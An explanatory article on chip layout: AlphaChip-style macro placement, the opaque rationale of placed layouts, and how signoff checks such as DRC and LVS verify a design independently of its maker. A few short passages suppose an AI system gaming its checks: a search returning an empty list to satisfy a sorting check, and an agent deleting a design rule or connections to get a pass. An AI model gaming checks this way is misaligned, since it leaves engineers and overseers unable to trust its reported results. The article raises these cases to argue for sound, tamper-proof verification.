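# How opaque chip layouts are checked, and what the checks cannot say about their quality

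## How a chip layout is made and what a macro placer decides

A chip layout is the drawing from which a factory makes an integrated circuit. It consists of flat shapes on a stack of layers, and it determines where every transistor and wire goes. Software has drawn most of these shapes for decades, and in recent years some of that software has included neural networks. The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google program that learns by trial and error where to put the large blocks of a circuit. It outputs a list of positions without reasons, so an engineer cannot tell from the file why a certain memory sits in the upper left corner. Chip companies still manufacture such layouts because every layout, however it was made, must first pass checks known as signoff. Signoff can show that a layout obeys the rules, but not that it is better than another layout. Placement researchers have argued since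 2022 about how AlphaChip's layouts compare with others.

### From hardware description to tape-out

One example of a block is Ariane, an open-source processor core often used as a test case in placement research. It begins as a hardware description, written in a language such as Verilog, which defines what the circuit does at each clock tick but contains no geometry.

A synthesis tool translates this text into a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them but not their positions. Most of the components are standard cells, small pre-designed logic gates or storage elements. Ariane has on the order of a hundred thousand of them, and a larger block may have millions. The rest are macros, large pre-designed blocks, usually memories, each of which the tools place as one piece. A common version of Ariane has 133 macros. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How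 Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, write the netlist as a pair (V, E), where V holds the components with their widths and heights and each element of E is a net, a connection that may join more than two components. Synthesis fixes the block's logic, but later steps can still swap a gate for a stronger version or insert a buffer, which only repeats a signal to strengthen it.

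The engineers then make the floorplan, which sets the outline of the block, the points on its edge where signals enter and leave, and usually the grid of wires that brings in power. Later steps cannot enlarge the outline, so if it proves too small, the team has to start again from the floorplan.

Macro placement then chooses positions and orientations for the macros within the outline. Memories are bulky, and most wires have to go around them or over them on the upper layers, so their positions affect all the later steps. The later tools normally treat the macros as fixed, so they can only partly compensate for a poor arrangement, by using longer wires and stronger gates. This is why Chen and colleagues say that macro placement greatly influences PPA (power, performance and area, the usual measures of a layout's quality).

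Standard-cell placement fills the remaining area with rows of gates. Clock-tree synthesis then builds the branching network that carries the clock signal to every storage element at nearly the same moment. This network needs buffers, which are additional gates, so some of the gates already placed have to shift a little to make room. Routing then draws the metal wires. Wire lengths are estimates until routing is done, after which the tools can calculate delays from the actual shapes.

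Signoff is the set of checks a layout must pass before it goes to manufacture. They test, among other things, whether the shapes obey the factory's geometric rules, whether they form the intended circuit, whether signals arrive in time and whether the logic still matches what the designers wrote. When a check fails, engineers move a wire or resize a gate and run the checks again. If the failure is too large for such repairs, they take the block back to placement or even to the floorplan. The process ends with tape-out, when the design team sends the finished layout for manufacture. The factory still adjusts the shapes on its masks to allow for how light behaves at very small scales, but the design team can no longer change anything without paying for new masks.

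### How AlphaChip places macros

Macro placement is difficult because there are so many possible arrangements. Ignoring the macros' sizes, 133 macros can be arranged on a grid of 30 by 30 positions in about 10^388 ways. The problem is also NP-hard (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023, revised late 2025), so nobody knows a fast method that finds the best arrangement for every netlist, and most theorists believe that none exists. Every macro placer therefore searches a tiny part of the space and returns the best arrangement it finds.

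Google's researchers published AlphaChip in *Nature* in June 2021 and released its open-source code, Circuit Training, in January 2022. *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (Goldie, 2025), a dissertation by one of AlphaChip's inventors, reports that the system has designed layouts in four successive generations of the TPU, Google's AI processor.

The method treats placement as a kind of board game. The program first lays a grid over the block, and each macro must be centred on a grid cell. There are too many standard cells to place one by one, so a partitioning program groups them into clusters, with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. A neural network then places the macros one at a time. At each turn, it takes the netlist and the positions so far and outputs a probability for every grid cell where the next macro would fit. The program draws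 a cell according to these probabilities and puts the macro there. After the last macro is placed, a force-directed method arranges the clusters, with connections pulling on them like springs and a repelling force keeping them from piling up. The program computes a score only after the clusters are arranged.

That score is the proxy cost, a quick estimate that takes the place of final PPA during the search. To get the real PPA of a placement, Cheng and colleagues had to run a commercial tool through the rest of the flow up to and including routing, which is much too slow for a program that needs to score many thousands of placements. For a placement p, the proxy cost is a weighted sum of three terms:

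proxy cost(p) = w₁ × wirelength(p) + w₂ × density(p) + w₃ × congestion(p)

The usual estimate of wirelength counts each net as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that encloses its connection points. A net with points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) needs a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so it counts as 7. Density measures how full the fullest grid cells are. Congestion compares the wires that will probably cross a region with the room for them, and lower values are better for all three measures.

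The choice of weights can decide which placement wins. Suppose placement A scores 0.10 on wirelength, 0.50 on density and 0.90 on congestion, while placement B scores 0.11, 0.50 and 0.86. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the totals are 0.80 for A and 0.79 for B, so B wins with the lower total. If the congestion weight is cut to 0.1, the totals become 0.440 and 0.446, and A wins. It is unclear which weights would best predict the finished chip, and Chen and colleagues call the effect of such factors on final PPA an open problem.

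The reward is the negative of the proxy cost, given once at the end of the game. Training makes the network more likely to repeat the choices that led to good scores and less likely to repeat the others, and then the game starts again. Cheng and colleagues allowed 400 rounds of training for a block, which is about 100,000 complete placements at the code's current default of 256 per round. A user can also start with a network already trained on other blocks, and Google released one in August 2024.

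Chen and colleagues criticise AlphaChip's late reward because it slows learning. For Ariane, 133 placement decisions share a single reward. MaskPlace, a later learned placer, instead gives a reward after each macro, based on the wirelength that macro adds. AlphaChip's late reward also makes a layout harder to explain, because it measures the whole arrangement and not the position of any one macro.

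### Annealing, analytical placers and human experts

Simulated annealing, a search method from the early 1980s, can minimise the same proxy cost on the same grid without a neural network. The program starts from a crude arrangement, such as macros in a spiral around the edge of the block, and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as swapping two macros or mirroring one. It keeps the change if the cost falls. If the cost rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that it lowers during the run. The search therefore accepts many changes that raise the cost early on, but almost none towards the end.

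Analytical placers express the objective as a smooth function of the components' coordinates and use its slope to find moves that reduce it. RePlAce, an academic analytical placer, models the components as electric charges, which spread apart where they are too dense. Such programs can move macros and standard cells at the same time, as can the commercial macro placer from the software company Cadence, which Cheng and colleagues included in their comparison.

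Human experts start from how the designers divided the circuit into units and how data flow between those units. They tend to keep macros near the edge, and they avoid notches and pockets of dead space. Chen and colleagues say that much of this is hard to formalise. For example, they say the regularity of an arrangement matters a great deal but is hard to quantify. Researchers disagree about which of all these methods gives the best layouts.

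### Opaque rationale

A design has an opaque rationale when people can inspect it but nobody can say why its maker chose it over the alternatives. The maker can be a person, a conventional algorithm or a learned model.

A reason for a macro's position, in the sense meant here, is a fact about the circuit that favoured it, such as "These two memories exchange data on every clock tick". An engineer could dispute such a reason, or use it again when the netlist changes. The program can always justify a position by the fact that the placement had the lowest proxy cost of all those it tried, but that answer is the same for every macro in every layout. An engineer can learn a little more by moving one macro, recomputing the cost and finding that it rises by, say, two per cent. However, this tests only one of an astronomical number of alternatives, and it gives a figure rather than an explanation.

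People also use the phrase "black box" for two other conditions, which have different remedies. One is a hidden procedure, where outsiders cannot see how the layout is made, and the remedy is to publish the procedure. Cadence, for example, does not publish the code of its placer. Cheng and colleagues found that two components of AlphaChip, the force-directed placement of clusters and the calculation of the proxy cost, came only as a compiled program that outsiders could not read, so they had to reverse-engineer both. Goldie maintains that AlphaChip is fully open-source.

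The other condition is that the recipient cannot inspect the result. A company that buys a macro may receive only its outline, the positions of its connection points and some timing figures, while the supplier keeps the shapes inside to itself. The buyer must then rely on someone who can examine those shapes.

A learned placer's layout need not have either of these problems. The file contains all the coordinates, and the code and the network's weights can be public, so that anyone can run the program. But even if Google released every remaining line of source code, we still wouldn't know why the memory is in the upper left corner. Its position resulted from a very large number of weights, a series of random draws and the outcomes of many thousands of earlier games, and nobody knows how to turn these into an explanation in terms of the circuit.

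Like learned placers, annealing produces opaque layouts, even though an annealing program is short enough for a student to understand in an afternoon. A complete log would record, for example, that the program swapped macros 17 and 52 at step 4,310,222 and that this slightly lowered the objective function, but it would contain no reason why macro 17 belongs where it ended up. Engineers have used annealing for placement since the 1980s, so layouts of this kind reached factories long before anyone trained a neural network to make them.

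The two methods still differ in how predictable they are on a new netlist. Someone who understands annealing can predict roughly how it will behave, while a trained network may do badly on a circuit unlike those in its training. Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained models to score macro positions as an expert would. One model picked the expert's position almost every time on the design it had trained on, but far less often on a very different design. This is a good reason to be wary of a learned placer as a tool, but it does not make a finished layout from one any harder to inspect.

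Human experts can explain their placements if asked soon enough, but their layouts do not record the reasons. Chen and colleagues collected 50 expert-assisted layouts for each of two designs. To learn from them, they had to assume an order in which the macros were placed, and that each of the expert's positions was better than a random legal one, because a finished layout records neither. An engineer who inherits a block from a colleague who has left the company is therefore in much the same position as one who receives a block from AlphaChip.

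### AI agents in the design flow in 2026

AI agents, here language models that operate design tools and respond to the results, now run far more of the flow than macro placement. In March 2026, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported a processor layout ready for tape-out after 12 hours of autonomous work from a 219-word requirements document. In November, *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) described an agent that took a small processor system from a written specification to a layout that passed physical signoff, with no human intervention after the start. When an outside tool rejects an intermediate result, the system records a diagnosis and revises the design. Companies are also adopting agents for commercial chips. In October, *3nm SoC Design Gains Agentic AI via Cadence and Socionext* (Hart, 2026) reported that the chip designer Socionext was using a Cadence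 agent for the physical design of a large 3-nanometre chip, though it had published no figures on the time saved. On 30 September, Synopsys (2026), another large vendor of design software, announced a joint model with OpenAI, GPT-Synopsys. According to *AI加速晶片開發* (林, 2026), Synopsys's chief executive said that the model's output must still pass signoff in the company's conventional tools, and human engineers have to approve the final result.

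## Checking a result without trusting what produced it

A layout from AlphaChip has to pass the same signoff checks as one drawn by hand. These checks take only the finished design and a specification, which states explicitly what the design must satisfy, so they don't depend on who or what drew the layout. Arithmetic can be checked in the same way. If someone claims that 5,302 − 1,847 = 3,455, we can add 3,455 to 1,847 and see whether we get 5,302, without knowing how they got their answer.

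### Checking a sorted list

Sorting is a common small example in research on such checks, and a check for it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a program receives the list (1, 5, 2) and should return the same numbers in ascending order. A checker that only compares each number in the output with the next one will accept the right answer, (1, 2, 5). It will also accept (1, 2, 4), an example from Gyurova's *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms* (2015) in which a hardware fault has turned the 5 into a 4. An empty list has no neighbouring pair that could be out of order, so a program that always returned one would also pass.

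The full specification therefore has two parts. The output must be in order, and it must contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Programmers often test the second part badly. As Gyurova points out, a checker that only checks that each output number appears in the input would accept (1, 2, 2) and (1, 5). Comparing the sums of the two lists would catch both errors, but it would miss (2, 2, 4), which is in order and has the same sum as the input, 8.

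Some quick tests do work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* (Namjoshi and Zuck, 2025) has the sorting program return an extra list giving the original position of each number in the output. If the program sorts (1, 5, 2) into (1, 2, 5), the extra list is (1, 3, 2), because the 2 was third in the input and the 5 was second. The checker looks up each position in the input, confirms that the number there matches the one in the output, and marks the position as used so that it can't count twice. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

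Another method needs no help from the sorting program. *Lecture 11*, a set of UC Davis course notes, turns each list into a polynomial, such as (x − 1)(x − 5)(x − 2) for the input above, and compares the two polynomials at a random value of x. If the lists have the same elements, the values always agree. For the wrong output (1, 2, 2), the difference between the polynomials is −3(x − 1)(x − 2), which is zero only when x is 1 or 2. A checker that draws x from a million whole numbers has at most a two-in-a-million chance of missing this error.

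### The four premises

The general argument for trusting a checked design has four premises:

1. The specification states the required properties.
2. The check reads only the design and the specification.
3. The check is sound, meaning that it never passes a design that violates the property it tests.
4. The maker cannot alter the check or the specification.

If all of these hold, a pass shows that the design has the required properties, whoever or whatever made it. Let S be the specification, d a design and C(S, d) the verdict. The check is sound if, for every d, C(S, d) = pass implies that d satisfies S. This covers every possible design, including those from an incompetent or hostile maker. Signoff on real chips meets the premises only approximately, and other fields vary in how many they meet.

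A check can test a result only against what its specification states. Suppose an office wants its invoices sorted by date, with invoices from the same day kept in the order they arrived. If the specification requires only order by date, a correct check will pass a list with each day's invoices out of order. Writing a check can reveal such gaps, because the programmer has to decide exactly what to test. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) reports that the developers of LEDA, a software library of algorithms, found a gap this way. While designing a checker for one program, they discovered that its specification relied on an unstated assumption that the network had no isolated points.

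Specifications also contain assumptions about the input, and a pass means little if these are false. Binary search, for example, looks for a number in a list by repeatedly halving the range, which works only if the list is sorted. When it reports that a number is absent, it can give as evidence two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger, that the number would have to lie between. In the unsorted list (3, 9, 4), a search for 4 ends between the 3 and the 9. A checker that looks only at those two entries will confirm that 4 is absent, although it is the last entry. McConnell and colleagues therefore define such a check as proving that either the input broke the assumption or the output is correct.

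An early version of LEDA included a program to decide whether a network is planar, which means that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The algorithm was well known to be correct, but a programming mistake made the program declare some planar networks non-planar. Users accepted these answers partly because they knew that the algorithm was sound. A check that relies on the maker's reputation, or on the maker's own report of success, can fail in the same way.

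A checker can still use data from whatever produced the result, as long as it tests that data. In the sorting example, the untrusted program supplies the list of positions, but no list could make the checker accept (1, 2, 4), because no position in the input holds a 4.

If a check is unsound, meaning that it passes some bad designs, the chance that a passing design is bad depends on who made it. Suppose a check passes every good design and one in a hundred bad ones. A careful maker produces one bad design in a thousand, while a careless maker produces one in two. About one in 100,000 of the careful maker's passing designs will be bad, compared with about one in 100 of the careless maker's.

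The risk is greater when the maker searches for designs that pass the check, as many optimisation programs do. If we trained a program to sort and rewarded it whenever its output was in order, it could earn the full reward by returning an empty list. Such a search may easily find a gap in the check that human mistakes would almost never slip through.

**Protection from tampering.** A sorting program that can write to the memory that holds its input could erase the input and return an empty list. Even a sound checker would pass this output, because it is in order and has the same elements as the now empty input. McConnell and colleagues describe two remedies. The checker can keep a private copy of the input, or it can prevent or monitor changes to the original. Tampering is a practical concern with AI agents that operate design tools, since an agent with permission to edit the rule file could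 get a pass by deleting a rule.

### Complete checks and small checkers

A check is complete if it passes every design that satisfies the specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Namjoshi and Zuck observe that a check that rejects every design is sound, because it never passes a bad one, but useless.

Wrongly rejecting a good result usually does much less harm than wrongly accepting a bad one. In Gyurova's system, processors running beyond their rated speed do the main computation, and a slower, reliable machine checks the answers. When the checker rejects a correct answer, the reliable machine has to repeat the computation, which takes time but does no other harm. A layout check that reports a problem where none exists makes extra work for the engineers. Such a check may also raise more false alarms on unusual layouts than on conventional ones, which could put a learned placer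 at a disadvantage but doesn't make a pass any less reliable.

This argument moves trust from the program that produces a result to the one that checks it, so a simple checker helps. LEDA's program for finding the largest set of non-overlapping pairs in a network has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. For planarity, the program has 900 lines and the checker has 130. These checkers are short enough that formally proving them correct is feasible. Namjoshi and Zuck proved their sorting checker correct with a proof assistant, a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs and checks each step. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes similar proofs for LEDA checkers. Commercial signoff tools are much larger, so their users must rely more on experience with them.

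Checking is often faster than solving, too. For problems of practical size, Gyurova puts the speedup at about 35 times for sorting and 10,000 times for systems of linear equations. But a slow check gives equally good evidence, and chip companies accept slow ones because a mistake in the masks is so expensive.

### One result, all inputs or a sample

Proving that a program is always correct covers every input, including those nobody has tried, but it takes much more work than checking each result. Namjoshi and Zuck cite a proof for one 1,000-line step of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. The proof took about 10,000 lines and more than a person-year. In another project, researchers changed the same kind of step to produce, for each translation, evidence that a separate program could check. This took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. Checking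 each result gives no assurance about future runs, but it catches any run that goes wrong.

Testing means running a program on sample inputs and comparing the outputs with known answers. It can find errors but cannot show that none remain, because an untested input may still give a wrong answer. For example, a version of Intel's Pentium processor reached customers with an incomplete table in its division hardware and gave wrong results for some divisions. McConnell and colleagues also object that testing works only on inputs whose answers are already known. With a checker, every run can serve as a test, even when nobody knows the answer beforehand.

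A chip company can manufacture a layout from AlphaChip without proof that the program handles every netlist. Good results on Ariane and other test cases are a reason to expect a usable layout for the next block, and so to spend time running the program, but that block still needs signoff. A placer that fails on nine netlists out of ten may be a poor purchase, but those failures don't make its layout for the tenth any worse if that layout passes sound checks.

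### Program checking

Computer scientists worked out these ideas in several places, mostly for ordinary software. Manuel Blum began to publish on program checking in 1988, and he and Sampath Kannan developed it into a theory. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, restate Blum's definition. Let π be a computational problem, P a program that is supposed to solve it, I an input and k a number that sets the level of confidence. A program checker for π must meet two conditions for every program P that always halts:

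- If P is correct on all inputs, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
- If P is wrong on I, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

With k = 20, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is less than one in a million. If P is right on I but wrong on some other input, the definition allows either verdict.

Blum's checkers can run P on other inputs to judge its answer on I. Kompella and Adleman use this to check modular exponentiation, which finds the remainder when a^b is divided by m and is central to much cryptography. Because a^b × a^f = a^(b+f), their checker picks a random f, runs the program with exponents b, f and b + f, and tests whether the product of the first two results equals the third, modulo m. If only the result for b is wrong, the test fails, at least when m is prime (other values need an extra step). Since the program might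 also be wrong for f or b + f, the checker first tests whether the program is right for most exponents.

One could also check a program P by running a second, correct program and comparing answers, but this would be pointless if the second program took as long as P and people already trusted it. Kompella and Adleman therefore call a checker fast only if it takes much less time than solving the problem, not counting its calls to P. Unlike a program checker, signoff never consults whatever made the layout, so engineers can still check a layout after its designer has left the company or someone has deleted the network that produced it.

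### Certifying algorithms

McConnell and colleagues define a certifying algorithm as one that, for an input x, must return both an output y and a witness w, also called a certificate, which is evidence that y is correct. The definition requires a test W(x, y, w) that is trivial to carry out. If the test succeeds, y must be a correct output for x, provided x meets any assumptions made about the input. There must also be a simple proof that success implies correctness, so that users can see for themselves why the witness is convincing.

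Suppose a program must decide whether a group of people can be split into two teams with no two acquaintances on the same team. If the answer is yes, the witness is the two teams. If it is no, the witness is a ring of acquaintances with an odd number of members, such as three people who all know one another. The members would have to alternate between the teams around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. Such a ring exists whenever a split is impossible, but a user who is given one doesn't need to know that theorem, or how the program found the ring, to check the answer.

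A full record of the program's computation cannot serve as a witness, because it does not meet the requirement of a simple proof. A checker could replay every step, but the user would still have to prove that those steps lead to a correct answer, which amounts to proving the program correct. A complete log of an annealing run cannot serve as a witness for the same reason. A valid witness shows that an output meets the specification, but does not have to show why the maker chose it over another valid output. For some problems, the specification can require the best possible output, and the witness must then prove that the output is optimal.

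Researchers still use this approach. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies it to tools that analyse other programs. These tools can output a witness with each verdict so that the verdict can be checked separately. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2025) proposes it for machine learning, where AI systems would output a certificate with each result.

### Translation validation

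*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) applies the same reasoning to compilers. It defines translation validation as a phase after each compiler run that verifies that the resulting code correctly implements the source program. The comparison does not depend on how the compiler produced the code. If an analysis program can establish that the two match, it writes a proof, and a very simple proof checker makes the final check. Otherwise it produces a counterexample, a case in which the two programs behave differently.

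The two programs may work in very different ways, so "correctly implements" needs an exact definition. Pnueli and colleagues require that every possible behaviour of the translated program correspond to a permitted behaviour of the source. One of their example programs reads a number, outputs it and counts down to 1 before reading the next, so inputs of 3 and 5 produce 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The source program produces each output in a single step, but the translation takes several, and its variables hold intermediate values along the way. The validation therefore compares the two programs only at one fixed point in each cycle, when the translation has finished its calculation.

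Pnueli and colleagues chose this approach partly because a proof about the compiler itself would have to be redone after every change, which "freezes" its design. The problem would be worse for a learned placer, since each round of training changes the network's weights. Individual results can still be validated the same way after each change. The approach also suits chip design because much of the work is translation, from hardware description to netlist to shapes.

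## Checking shapes and connections

Two of the signoff checks work on the drawn shapes. The design-rule check (DRC) tests whether the shapes obey the manufacturer's geometric rules, which are specified in a rule file. The layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) extracts the circuit that the shapes form and tests whether it matches the netlist that specifies the intended circuit.

### The rule file

A finished layout usually reaches these checks as a GDS file, which stores polygons by layer. Some layers define parts of transistors, and others define the metal wires or the vias, which are vertical connections between one metal layer and the next. The foundry, which will manufacture the chip, supplies a rule file, or deck, with the limits for each layer in a form that checking software can run.

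FOSS EDA Tools, an online code repository, hosts the metal rules for a 180-nanometre process from the foundry GlobalFoundries. Wires on the lowest metal layer must be at least 0.23 µm (230 nm) wide and at least 0.23 µm apart. Each piece of metal must also have an area of at least 0.1444 µm². A square 0.23 µm on a side is wide enough, but it fails because its area is only 0.053 µm². A strip of the minimum width must be at least about 0.63 µm long to pass.

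Some rules depend on context. In the same table, the required gap grows to 0.3 µm next to a piece of metal more than 10 µm long and wide. Newer processes have many more rules of this kind, such as a larger gap at the end of a wire or where two wires run side by side for a long way. Ferguson's *The IC designers complete guide to design rule checking* says these rules multiplied in the early 2000s, when features shrank below 130 nm and the limits of optical printing made a shape's neighbours matter. Rules can also have exemptions. SkyWater PDK's *Periphery Rules* require 6.3 µm between certain deep regions of the silicon, except inside areas that carry a particular marker.

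An enclosure rule requires the metal to extend past a via by a set margin, so that the via still lands on metal if the factory prints the two layers slightly misaligned. A density rule sets how much of an area the metal must cover, because the factory polishes each layer flat and sparse areas wear differently from dense ones. GlobalFoundries requires each metal layer in this process to cover more than 30% of the die. If the wires on one layer cover 0.25 mm² of a 1 mm² die, the designers must add more than 0.05 mm² of dummy metal, which carries no signal.

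Foundries also describe the rules in manuals, and somebody has to translate these into code. In an example from *DRC-Coder* (2024), a language model interprets a spacing rule given partly in text and partly as a drawing, then writes the check. Krinke, Fischbach and Lienig (2024), in *Layout Verification Using Open-Source Software*, instead translated rules from a more abstract notation, generating code for nearly 74% of the more than 1,000 rules of one commercial 180 nm process. A mistake in translation could make DRC unsound even if the manual were right.

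### Finding a violation

The tool first merges shapes that touch, so a wire drawn in three pieces becomes one polygon, and then applies geometric operations. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* traces nearly all design rules back to a few basic relations between shapes. In the scripts that Krinke and colleagues describe, each rule computes a layer of error shapes, and the layout passes if that layer is empty. The operation AND, for example, keeps only the area that two layers share, so a rule that forbids two layers from overlapping reports whatever AND returns. To check enclosure, a tool can enlarge each via by the required margin and subtract the metal. Anything left is a place where the metal does not extend far enough.

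Width and spacing rules compare edges that face each other, with metal between them for width and a gap between them for spacing. Suppose a rule requires 40 nm between wires. This is a realistic figure. In ASAP7, a 7-nanometre process invented for academic research, the wires on the top metal layer repeat every 80 nm, according to VLSIDA's *ASU/ARM ASAP7 Predictive 7 nm FinFET PDK*, which leaves 40 nm between wires 40 nm wide. The layout contains two horizontal wires, with positions in nanometres:

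| Wire | Left end (x) | Right end (x) | Lower edge (y) | Upper edge (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 500 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 200 | 900 | 76 | 116 |

Between x = 200 and x = 500, the gap is 76 − 40 = 36 nm, which is 4 nm too small. The tool reports the violation and its location. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents reports in which each entry has the rule's identifier, a short description, the type of geometry (here a pair of edges) and the coordinates.

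A real layer has far too many edges to compare each one with every other. A million edges make about 500 billion pairs. He, Ma and Yu (2022), in *X-Check*, describe the usual solution, a sweep across the layout. For horizontal edges, the task is to report every pair whose ranges in x overlap and whose heights differ by less than the required distance δ:

[l₁, r₁] ∩ [l₂, r₂] ≠ ∅ and |y₁ − y₂| < δ

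The program sorts the ends of all the edges by x and moves an imaginary vertical line from left to right. It keeps a list, ordered by height, of the edges that the line crosses. When the line reaches the left end of an edge, the program looks in the list for edges less than δ away, reports them and adds the new edge to the list. When the line reaches the right end, the program removes the edge from the list.

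In the example, the program adds the upper edge of A, at a height of 40, to the list at x = 0. At x = 200, it reaches the lower edge of B, at a height of 76, and searches the list for edges between 36 and 116. It finds the upper edge of A and reports the pair. At x = 500, it removes A from the list, so it never compares A with a wire that begins at x = 600. A second sweep, from bottom to top, handles the vertical edges.

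Because the list is sorted, the program can find nearby edges without reading all of it. The running time is proportional to n log n + k, where n is the number of edges and k is the number of violations. For a million edges, n log₂ n is about 20 million, which is about 1/25,000 of the number of pairs of edges.

Moving B up by 4 nm repairs this violation, but it may cause another. If a third wire, C, has its lower edge at y = 156, the move reduces the gap between B and C from exactly 40 nm to 36 nm. The engineer can move C as well, or leave B in place and move A down if there is room below it. Any via on a moved wire has to move too, or the metal may no longer enclose it. Engineers therefore run DRC again after each round of repairs.

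Modern tools save time by checking a repeated block once instead of everywhere it appears. *OpenDRC* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) also divides the layout into regions that cannot affect one another, so many processors can work at once. Even so, He, Ma and Yu cite an industrial partner's report that a complete DRC of a 5 nm design takes more than a day on more than 2,000 processor cores.

Part of the reason is the number of rules, which Krinke and colleagues put at several hundred to several thousand for each process. Semiconductor Engineering's *Transforming DRC Closure At Advanced Nodes*, a sponsored article about a Siemens tool, describes an unfinished 3 nm design in which 3,400 checks reported more than 600 million violations. One error in a block that appears a million times can produce a million violations, so the total is not a count of separate mistakes. Gianfagna's *How to Overcome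 the Advanced Node Physical Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the number of required checks has quadrupled as processes have shrunk. The number of metal layers also rose from 14 to 25 between the 7 nm and 2 nm generations.

### Rules as a summary of manufacturing experience

A design rule summarises what a foundry has learned about which shapes it can manufacture reliably. More chips fail as gaps get smaller, but there is no sharp change between, say, 40 nm and 39 nm, so the foundry has to choose a limit. Larger minimum gaps raise the yield, the share of chips that work, but they also make each chip larger and therefore more expensive.

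Foundries base the rules on measurements of a new process before production, then add more when problems appear in production, according to an engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Design Rule Complexity Rising* (2018). In older processes, they often relaxed their cautious early rules once they had more data, but this mostly stopped at around 20 nm. Below 28 nm, each foundry's rule deck is unique, so a layout that passes at one foundry may fail at another.

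Experience can also lead to poor rules. From about the 130 nm generation, factories recommended using two vias in place of one because they assumed that vias fail randomly and independently. John Kibarian, who runs the chip-analysis company PDF Solutions, told the magazine that the failure rate could depend on the surrounding layout, and that a single via with plenty of metal around it sometimes failed less often. Some decks have become so large that nobody is sure why certain rules still exist, but a tool can test a layout against those rules just as exactly. Rules also miss some real manufacturing failures, which is a weakness of the specification rather than the calculation.

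### Extracting and comparing the circuit

Deleting wire B would clear the spacing violation, just as moving it would. Even a layout containing only dummy metal could pass DRC. LVS exists because shapes that follow the design rules can still form the wrong circuit, or no circuit at all.

The LVS tool begins by extracting a netlist from the shapes. A transistor forms where a strip of gate material crosses an active region of the silicon, so the tool finds transistors by applying AND to those two layers, then measures each one's length and width. To find the nets, it groups conducting shapes that touch on the same layer and joins groups on different layers wherever a via connects them. It also combines parts that act as one. For example, designers often draw a wide transistor as several narrow ones side by side, so the tool counts four parallel transistors, each 1 µm wide, as one transistor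 4 µm wide.

The result is a graph of devices and nets, in which each device terminal is a link between a device and a net. The tool builds the same kind of graph from the intended netlist and looks for a one-to-one match between the two graphs. Each device must correspond to one of the same type and size, and each of its terminals must connect to the corresponding net. Most internal nets have no names in the layout, so the tool must work out the match from the structure. It can start by grouping devices by type, and nets by the number and kind of terminals on them. It then repeatedly divides the groups according to what their members connect to. If a group ends up with more members in one graph than in the other, the circuits differ.

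Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AnalogLayoutWorld*, provide a real example of a layout that passed DRC and failed LVS. They asked AI agents to lay out 40 analog circuits from fixed netlists. One was a comparator, a circuit that decides which of two voltages is higher. It contains a pair of transistors that should each be controlled by the other's output, so that a small difference between the outputs grows until one is high and the other low. An agent running the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drew a compact layout with no DRC violations, but it swapped the nets at the two gates, the terminals that control the transistors. If we call the transistors T1 and T2 and the output nets P and Q, the connections were:

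| Transistor | Output net | Gate net in the netlist | Gate net in the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | P | Q | P |
| T2 | Q | P | Q |

Each wire had a legal width and lay a legal distance from its neighbours, so DRC found no errors. All twelve external connections also had the right names. But in the layout each transistor's gate shared a net with its own output, while in the netlist it did not. Swapping the names P and Q would not help, because each transistor's gate and output would still share a net. No one-to-one match exists, so LVS rejected the layout.

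Such failures were fairly common among the weaker agents. GLM-5.3, in one of its two configurations, passed DRC in 80.0% of attempts but LVS in only 69.2%, so at least one attempt in ten had legal shapes but the wrong circuit. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general-purpose model, passed DRC in 99.2% of attempts and LVS in 98.3%.

LVS also catches shorts (two nets that touch but should be separate), opens (a net split into two pieces), and devices of the wrong size. GPT-6 Astra repeatedly tried a folded resistor to save space in one circuit, but the length the tool extracted did not match the netlist. The model then switched to a straight resistor about 203 µm long, which passed LVS but made the block far too elongated for the benchmark's separate limit on shape.

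LVS compares structure, not behaviour, so it can reject a circuit that would work. Suppose a router swaps two address wires of an ordinary memory that starts out empty. Some words are then stored at different locations, but the processor reads each one back from the location where it was written, so the memory still works. LVS fails the layout anyway. LVS also uses the final netlist, which already includes the buffers and stronger gates that the layout tools added, so it cannot show that those changes preserved the original logic.

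Liu and colleagues' benchmark counted an AI agent's repair of DRC violations as successful if the layout then passed DRC, so an agent could have succeeded by deleting connections. DRC alone could not rule this out, so they later compared netlists extracted before and after 648 successful repairs by three models. They found no changed connections or devices.

### Errors from macro placement

A macro placer does not draw wires or alter the inside of a memory, so it can cause only certain kinds of error. The simplest is an overlap between two macros. If an overlap reached signoff, shapes from the two memories would intersect, and both DRC and LVS would fail. Overlaps rarely get that far, because a program can detect them by comparing the macros' outlines. AlphaChip chooses only among grid cells where the next macro fits. Analytical placers often allow overlaps during the search and remove them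 in a later step called legalisation, which moves each component to a permitted position.

A placer can also block a macro's pins, the points where wires connect to it. A memory may have all its pins along one side, and if that side is pressed against another macro, wires cannot reach them. The router must then leave some nets open, which LVS reports, or force wires into gaps that are too narrow, which DRC reports. The macros are normally fixed in place by then, so engineers may have to return to macro placement and leave more room.

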